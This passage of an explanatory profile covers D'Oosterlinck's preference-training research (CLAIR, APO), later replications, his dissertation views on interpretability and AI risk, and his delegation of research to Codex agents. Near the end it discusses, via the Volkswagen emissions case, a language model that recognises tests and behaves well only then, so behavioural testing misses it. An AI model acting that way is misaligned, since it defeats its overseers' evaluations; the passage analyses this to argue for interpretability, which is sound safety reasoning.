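The control dataset gives the best evidence that minimal contrast matters. Imitating GPT-4-turbo's answers helped Llama a little, but all four objectives that compare those answers with Llama's own made it worse, so the comparison must have caused the decline. The likelihoods of the answers also changed in much the same way during training on CLAIR as on the control pairs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that the objectives exploit any difference between paired answers, and that far more of the differences in CLAIR are relevant to quality than in the control pairs.

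The experiment also showed DPO's ambiguity. On held-out pairs, DPO first behaved like APO-zero, with high rewards, and then like APO-down, with low ones. DPO was not the best method on any dataset. D'Oosterlinck writes in the dissertation that the APO objective suited to the situation always gave the best results. That holds for three of the datasets, but on the control pairs plain imitation beat both versions of APO.

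### How much the result can bear

The 7.65-point gain comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, which the team picked by its score on the same test. The average CLAIR checkpoint trained with APO-zero gained 2.93 points, closing about 17% of the gap. A score on roughly a thousand questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the best of 18 scores is usually due partly to luck.

The team also tested the models on a second version of MixEval-Hard, from August 2024, which had different questions. CLAIR with APO-zero came first again, gaining 5.95 points at best and 4.39 on average. But APO-zero trained on the model's own judged answers gained 5.35 at best, so CLAIR's lead in best results shrank from 3 points to 0.6. Paired KTO and APO-down, two of the objectives that had lowered the score with the control pairs, now had checkpoints slightly above the starting score.

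About half of the 7.65 points came from TriviaQA, which supplies 267 of the 988 questions in a breakdown of the first version. The best CLAIR model's score rose from 34.3% to 49.2% on those questions, but fell from 43.7% to 39.0% on the 231 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

A different combination scored highest on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers without knowing the correct ones. After a correction for length, APO-down with the model's own judged answers gained 7.63 points, and CLAIR with APO-zero gained 5.08. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues prefer MixEval-Hard because its questions have known answers. They also doubt that the length correction works for a model whose answers are always longer than its competitors', because nobody can observe how good its short answers would be.

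KTO did better in a further test, in which the team split every pair into two single answers and compared the original KTO with an unpaired version of APO-zero. KTO's best checkpoint gained more with CLAIR (3.75 points to 1.40) and with outside answers (2.10 to −0.40), while APO-zero did better with the other two datasets. On the August questions, KTO with CLAIR reached 5.80, close to paired APO-zero's 5.95. KTO could take up to 60% longer to train.

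This test also suggests that the results are fragile. APO-zero's loss is the sum of one term for the better answer and one for the worse, so splitting the pairs leaves the total loss the same, apart from a constant. The paired and unpaired runs should therefore differ only in how training groups the answers into steps. Yet on CLAIR the best gain fell from 7.65 to 1.40. Either the grouping matters far more than the theory suggests, or results vary a lot from run to run. The paper's standard deviations measure variation among the checkpoints of one run, so the main runs would need to be repeated several times to tell which explanation is right.

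These results come from one base model with 8 billion parameters, one reviser and one main benchmark, all from 2024 or earlier. The reviser was much stronger than the model it corrected. A developer that already has the strongest model available would instead need human revisers or several models working together, which the team suggests but did not try.

### Uptake and later tests

Developers have adopted APO more visibly than CLAIR. The team used TRL, Hugging Face's open training library, for its experiments, and TRL now offers both versions of APO as settings, according to Mintlify's *dpo trainer*, a copy of the library's documentation. EasyDeL, another open library, also lists both. A developer who already uses DPO can try either version by changing one line.

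Hugging Face used APO to train SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. *SmolLM3* (2025) reports that APO was more stable than DPO and performed better in Hugging Face's own tests. *The Smol Training Playbook*, also from Hugging Face, compares several objectives. APO-zero raised the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by 15 to 20 points over the model before preference training. It also had the best overall results on tests further from the training data, so the developers kept it.

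This is independent support for anchoring, since the model, data and team were all different. It doesn't support minimal contrast. For SmolLM3's extended reasoning mode, Qwen3-32B wrote the better answers and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the worse ones, each from scratch. Such pairs resemble the control dataset that made Llama worse, but here they helped. One possible reason is that both models belong to the same family and may write in a similar style. Another is that neither answer came from SmolLM3 itself.

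Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, looked more directly at what a model learns from a preference pair. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on answers that differed in the number of sections with bold headings. The model wrote about 5.9 sections before training and 4.4 after training to imitate answers with three. After DPO trained it to prefer three sections to two, it wrote 81, and nearly every word became a heading. When both answers had three sections, DPO changed almost nothing. A single consistent difference is evidently a very strong signal, as D'Oosterlinck's argument for minimal contrast would suggest, but the model can also exaggerate that difference far beyond what the examples show.

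Geng and colleagues also tested the situation that worried D'Oosterlinck, in which the model is better than both answers. They removed the answers by stronger models from UltraFeedback and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. Imitating the better answers cut its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while plain DPO raised it slightly, to 64.5. Imitation was as harmful as D'Oosterlinck's argument implies, but DPO avoided the harm without an anchor. In the 2024 experiment, DPO lowered the rewards of both answers for most of its training, as APO-down does by design, which may explain the result here. Training the same model on the same pairs with APO-down would show whether the anchor adds any benefit.

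In a larger experiment, Geng and colleagues paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from a Qwen model half that size. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3, a leading open model whose developers had used much larger models to write the answers and GPT-4o to judge them. As long as the better answer in a pair was not much worse than the trained model's own, the quality gap between the two answers mattered most. This fits D'Oosterlinck's view that the model learns from the difference within a pair, but it fits less well with keeping revisions small, because a small revision often brings only a small improvement. D'Oosterlinck had already called this trade-off an open question.

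Developers of open models have since tended to favour large gaps in quality between the two responses in a pair. According to the slides in RLHF Book's *from research to practice*, the developers of Olmo 3 (December 2025) deliberately included weak models and picked the worst response as the rejected one in each pair, and SmolLM3's developers had already done something similar.

Attention has also moved on from preference pairs. RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* likens the excitement over variants of DPO in 2024 to that over reinforcement learning in 2025 and tool use in 2026. In reinforcement learning, a model receives rewards for its own attempts at a task, so training doesn't depend on a fixed set of pairs. After SmolLM3's release, Hugging Face applied reinforcement learning to the model's mode without long reasoning, using maths problems with checkable answers. The score on AIME 2025, a mathematics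 competition, was nearly double what methods like APO had achieved.

D'Oosterlinck contributed to this shift with a 2025 paper, written with Noah Ziems, Omar Khattab and others, on reinforcement learning for language programs that solve a task through several model calls. Every step in such a program has to be trained using a score for the final result.

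## D'Oosterlinck's own statements on interpretability, AI risk and automated research

Most of D'Oosterlinck's published general opinions are in the introductory chapters of his dissertation, which he wrote in late 2024. Besides summarizing his experiments, he discusses whether anyone needs interpretability, how seriously to take warnings of catastrophe, and where both fields are heading. His experiments on restaurant reviews and an 8-billion-parameter chatbot can't settle these questions, and he hedges many of his answers.

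### Whether interpretability has a practical use

D'Oosterlinck begins with the usual case for interpretability. Nobody can test a self-driving car in every situation it will meet, so engineers want to understand how it makes decisions. If it runs a red light, investigators want to know why. People can already read and debug other safety-critical software, and they can often prove mathematically that it behaves as intended.

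He then gives two comparisons to argue that interpretability is often unnecessary. The Wright brothers made their first powered flight in 1903 through observation and trial and error, before anyone had a complete theory of aerodynamics. People also trust their friends and colleagues without knowing what goes on in their brains. They watch how someone behaves, come to expect that person to cope with new situations, and tolerate some mistakes. When a mistake would be very serious, they add safeguards. D'Oosterlinck concludes that most uses of AI don't require interpretability, although developers should pursue it whenever they can.

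Both comparisons are weaker than they seem. In 1901 the Wrights went beyond test flights and measured the lift of small model wings in a homemade wind tunnel, because their gliders had performed worse than the published figures predicted. This gave them a partial understanding of how the parts worked, which is roughly what interpretability researchers want. People trust friends and colleagues partly because they assume that other minds work much like their own. D'Oosterlinck mentions this assumption but doesn't ask whether it holds for a neural network. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to doubt that it does, since he titled an essay on AI *An Alien Mind* (2026) and its first section "Intellect we don't fully understand".

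D'Oosterlinck's most original argument comes at the end of the interpretability chapter, under the heading "The Paradox of Practical Interpretability?" It has four steps:

1. Every explanation of a model simplifies what the model does, so every explanation is partly wrong.
2. Anyone who wants to use an explanation for a practical purpose, such as deciding whether a system is safe to release, must first check how wrong it is.
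3. Checking it means changing something and measuring how the model responds.
4. The same effort could go into testing directly for whatever the person wanted to know, with no need for the explanation.

D'Oosterlinck concludes that it is "not clear" whether interpretability offers anything practical that direct testing could not.

His own data illustrate the argument. Before anyone tested an explanation, the edited reviews in CEBaB had already shown that BERT reacts more strongly to service than people do. A review site that wants to know whether its model gives too much weight to service could likewise use edited reviews directly, instead of applying an explanation method and then checking the answer with them.

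Step 4 is the weakest, because checking an explanation can be much easier than finding the problem without one. The CEBaB edits cover only the four aspects that the researchers chose in advance. If a model also reacted to any mention of prices, none of the edits would be designed to reveal it. If an explanation method pointed to prices, the researchers could confirm or refute that with a few dozen new edits. D'Oosterlinck nearly raises this objection when he cites Zachary Lipton, who sees the main purpose of interpretability as capturing aspects of a system that are otherwise hard to measure. He replies that validating an explanation also requires measurement. That is true, but testing one specific claim takes far fewer measurements than searching through everything a model might do.

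An explanation method may also need less testing over time. A Causal Proxy Model, for example, no longer needs edited reviews once it is trained. This saves effort only if the new reviews resemble the old ones, though direct testing has the same limitation.

### Reasons to study models anyway, and where the field may go

D'Oosterlinck sees other reasons to continue the research. He finds large neural networks interesting in themselves and thinks studying them could produce new mathematical and statistical tools. It may also help scientists form hypotheses about natural intelligence. Researchers can rerun a neural network under slightly different conditions as often as they like, which is impossible with a human mind, and many experiments on people would be unethical. He adds that nobody knows how closely artificial and natural intelligence correspond.

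He also wants other people to be able to check whether a company is right when it says that a certain computation represents a certain concept. After the study in which he and his colleagues found serious faults in OpenAI's explanations of single neurons, he wrote that "even in large, well-funded labs" it is alarmingly easy to believe in explanations that mean nothing.

In his dissertation, D'Oosterlinck applies the same standard to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers look at what activates each feature and give it a label, such as "cat". D'Oosterlinck credits Anthropic with one of the first major efforts of this kind, but objects that researchers don't always check whether the features have the effects their labels imply. A feature, like a single neuron,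 can be active without the model using it. An experimenter could test this by switching the "cat" feature off and seeing whether the model's answers about cats change while its other answers stay the same. D'Oosterlinck would also like to train the autoencoders on counterfactual examples, much as he trained Causal Proxy Models, so that they learn features that predict the model's behaviour. He had not tested this proposal.

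D'Oosterlinck is less sure about the future of interpretability than about the future of alignment. He thinks ordinary users are unlikely to drive progress, because they rarely need to know why a system gave an answer and will need to know less often as systems become more reliable. He thinks strict rules on auditability, safety and privacy could create the demand instead. He strongly believes that future techniques will be causal, and he expects the best ones to use a second AI system trained to interpret the first.

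Both forecasts describe his own research programme, which is a reason to discount them a little. The first would also be hard to prove wrong, since by his definition every explanation already makes a causal claim. The second is more specific. HyperDAS, which trains one network to find concepts inside another, fits it well but isn't independent confirmation, because he co-wrote the paper.

His point about reliability applies more to users than to developers. Testers will notice within an afternoon if a chatbot fails once in ten conversations. If it fails once in a million, they will probably never see the failure, and may have more reason to examine the model's internals.

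D'Oosterlinck predicts that data quality and the exact form of the preference objective will remain crucial for alignment. The shift towards reinforcement learning has since made preference pairs less central, but data quality will almost certainly matter under any method.

### Catastrophe, present harms and behavioural tests

D'Oosterlinck uses the word "alignment" broadly. He reasons that no engineer sets out to build a system that fails, so he counts every failure, including poor results in mathematics, as a degree of misalignment. He admits that this definition is imprecise. He distinguishes it from the popular meaning, in which a powerful system causes a catastrophe because its goal differs slightly from what its makers wanted. His example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip factory, where an AI told to maximize production might enslave or eradicate humanity to do so.

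D'Oosterlinck wrote in late 2024 that the doomsday side of alignment "firmly remain[s] in the realm of science fiction". He gave no argument for this, and began the sentence with "Currently", which limited the claim to the time of writing. He also thought such stories showed why alignment matters as systems become more powerful, and noted that researchers had begun to study the scenarios seriously. He was more concerned with harms AI could already cause, and named misinformation, hacking and plagiarism.

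Pachocki took the more distant prospect seriously much earlier. In mid-2023, over a year before D'Oosterlinck finished the dissertation, Pachocki saw early results from OpenAI's reasoning models and became convinced that machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" would arrive within his lifetime. By September 2026 he was calling for stronger safeguards and international coordination. D'Oosterlinck also joined OpenAI, but that doesn't show that the two now agree.

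According to D'Oosterlinck, present and future harms pose the same technical problem, which is that a designer wanted a safe and effective system and got something else. This is a reasonable description of the cause, but the remedies may differ. A developer who finds that a chatbot helps with plagiarism can correct it and release a new version. After a catastrophe there might be no second attempt, so the developer would need to find the fault beforehand.

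He proposes finding faults by testing behaviour extensively in a wide range of representative situations. Some uncertainty will remain, and developers will have to trust that the benefits outweigh the risks. Yet earlier in the dissertation he calls the weakness of AI evaluation arguably one of the field's most pressing practical problems. General-purpose chatbots need tests in many subjects, and as they improve, only the best human experts can write questions that are hard enough. This is expensive, and a new benchmark may be obsolete within months. He warns that poor measurement could be disastrous, because policy and decisions about safe deployment depend on accurate measurement.

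Testing may still be the best option available, but it can't rule out rare failures, which is an argument for interpretability that he doesn't develop. If a model passes all of n independent tests, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n, since (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is about 0.05. After 10,000 tests, the true rate could still be 0.03%, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. This bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use.

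That assumption fails if a system can recognise a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the standard laboratory emissions test and fully switched on the pollution controls only during the test. The cars passed for years, until researchers measured their exhaust on ordinary roads. More realistic behavioural testing exposed the deception, as D'Oosterlinck would hope. But exhaust is easy to measure on the road, while some of the situations in which a dangerous AI system might misbehave are too risky to stage. Language models also sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. If a model behaved well only when it detected a test, it would pass, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem.

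D'Oosterlinck doesn't discuss this possibility in these chapters. It matters for his paradox because an explanation might provide something that direct testing can't. If researchers could find the internal numbers that distinguish a test from real use, they could change those numbers, as in the neuron study, and see whether the model's behaviour changed. They would still have to show that they had found the right numbers, which proved difficult in that study. Rewriting the test to look more realistic wouldn't achieve the same thing, because they couldn't be sure that the model no longer detected the test.

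The dissertation contains little on governance. D'Oosterlinck asks who should decide what counts as misuse, who owns the data used in training, and who is to blame when a system fails, but does not answer these questions. His listed talks up to 2024 are mostly about his papers, drug safety and uses of language models. The last of them, "Are we still aligned?", was about preference learning. No later talk, post or interview in which he discusses AI risk or governance has been found, and his best-known later statement is about productivity.

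### Automating research with Codex

D'Oosterlinck was already delegating most of his programming to AI in 2024. In his dissertation, he writes that he spends "almost no time writing code anymore" and instead thinks about what the code should do and how it should handle unusual cases, then explains this to an AI system. His essay of 5 February 2026 on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, describes much more extensive delegation.

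The details below come from a retelling by gu-log, except for the essay's opening and the passage that Willison quotes. Gu-log credits the essay to "Karel Doostrlnck", the handle on D'Oosterlinck's Hugging Face profile. The retelling is in the voice of an AI model and tends to exaggerate. For example, its headline describes him as spending $10,000 a month, but in the opening he writes that he spent this amount in one particular month. He adds that this spending made him one of the heaviest users on his team and was "totally worth it".

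According to gu-log, D'Oosterlinck used a simple setup of several working copies of the code, each with its own editor window, and no special software to coordinate them. As Codex worked, it saved notes and small helper programs, which he never opened, in his personal folder so that later sessions could build on earlier ones.

D'Oosterlinck described two main uses of Codex. The first was preparing experiments in parts of the code he didn't know. In the passage Willison quotes, Codex searches OpenAI's internal Slack discussions, fetches experimental code mentioned there, and copies over useful changes. It writes up what it found, with links to the sources, then sets up the experiment and chooses many of its settings. D'Oosterlinck says he couldn't have made those choices himself "without much more effort".

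The second was generating ideas. Codex went through Slack channels, screenshots, documents and spreadsheets about the behaviour of OpenAI's models, and in a few hours produced more than 700 hypotheses to test. With GPT-5.3-Codex, then a new model, D'Oosterlinck began instructing a single agent, which directed others to search Slack, study or write code, or analyse data. gu-log reports that he still spoke to the specialized agents directly for the most important tasks.

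This way of working resembles the trust in colleagues that he describes in the dissertation. He judged Codex by its results and did not read its notes. He could check where a claim came from by following the links in its summaries, but a mistake in the notes could persist from one session to the next. The experimental settings are also hard to check, since he says choosing them himself would have taken much more work.

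As a case report, the essay shows that a researcher at a leading laboratory could delegate these tasks in early 2026 and found the results worth the money. It can't show how much faster his research became, because it doesn't compare his work with similar projects done without Codex. He also worked for the company that sells Codex, and people enthusiastic enough to write such an essay are unlikely to be typical users.

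The value of the 700 hypotheses depends on how many turned out to be both true and worth knowing, and neither account gives that number. If all of them were false and he tested each at the usual 5% significance level, about 35 would still appear true. Each test also takes time and computing power, so a long list is useful only if someone can pick out the promising hypotheses.

Pachocki described a similar division of labour in 2026, saying he wouldn't yet let AI "take the reins and design the whole thing", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. OpenAI planned to release an AI "research intern" that September, for tasks that would take a person a few days, and a full AI researcher by March 2028. Preparing an experiment and searching old discussions for ideas both fit the intern's job. By his own account, D'Oosterlinck still decided what to investigate.

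He ended by claiming more broadly that "our modern institutions can be made so much more efficient". He had obtained knowledge from across OpenAI without arranging a meeting or asking anyone, and thought other organizations could do the same. But OpenAI is an unusually easy case, because its staff write down much of their work in searchable channels and have generous access to AI agents. A hospital or a ministry has confidential records that an agent may not be allowed to combine, and much of what its staff know isn't written down. Searching old messages also can't settle disagreements or decide who is responsible, as meetings do.
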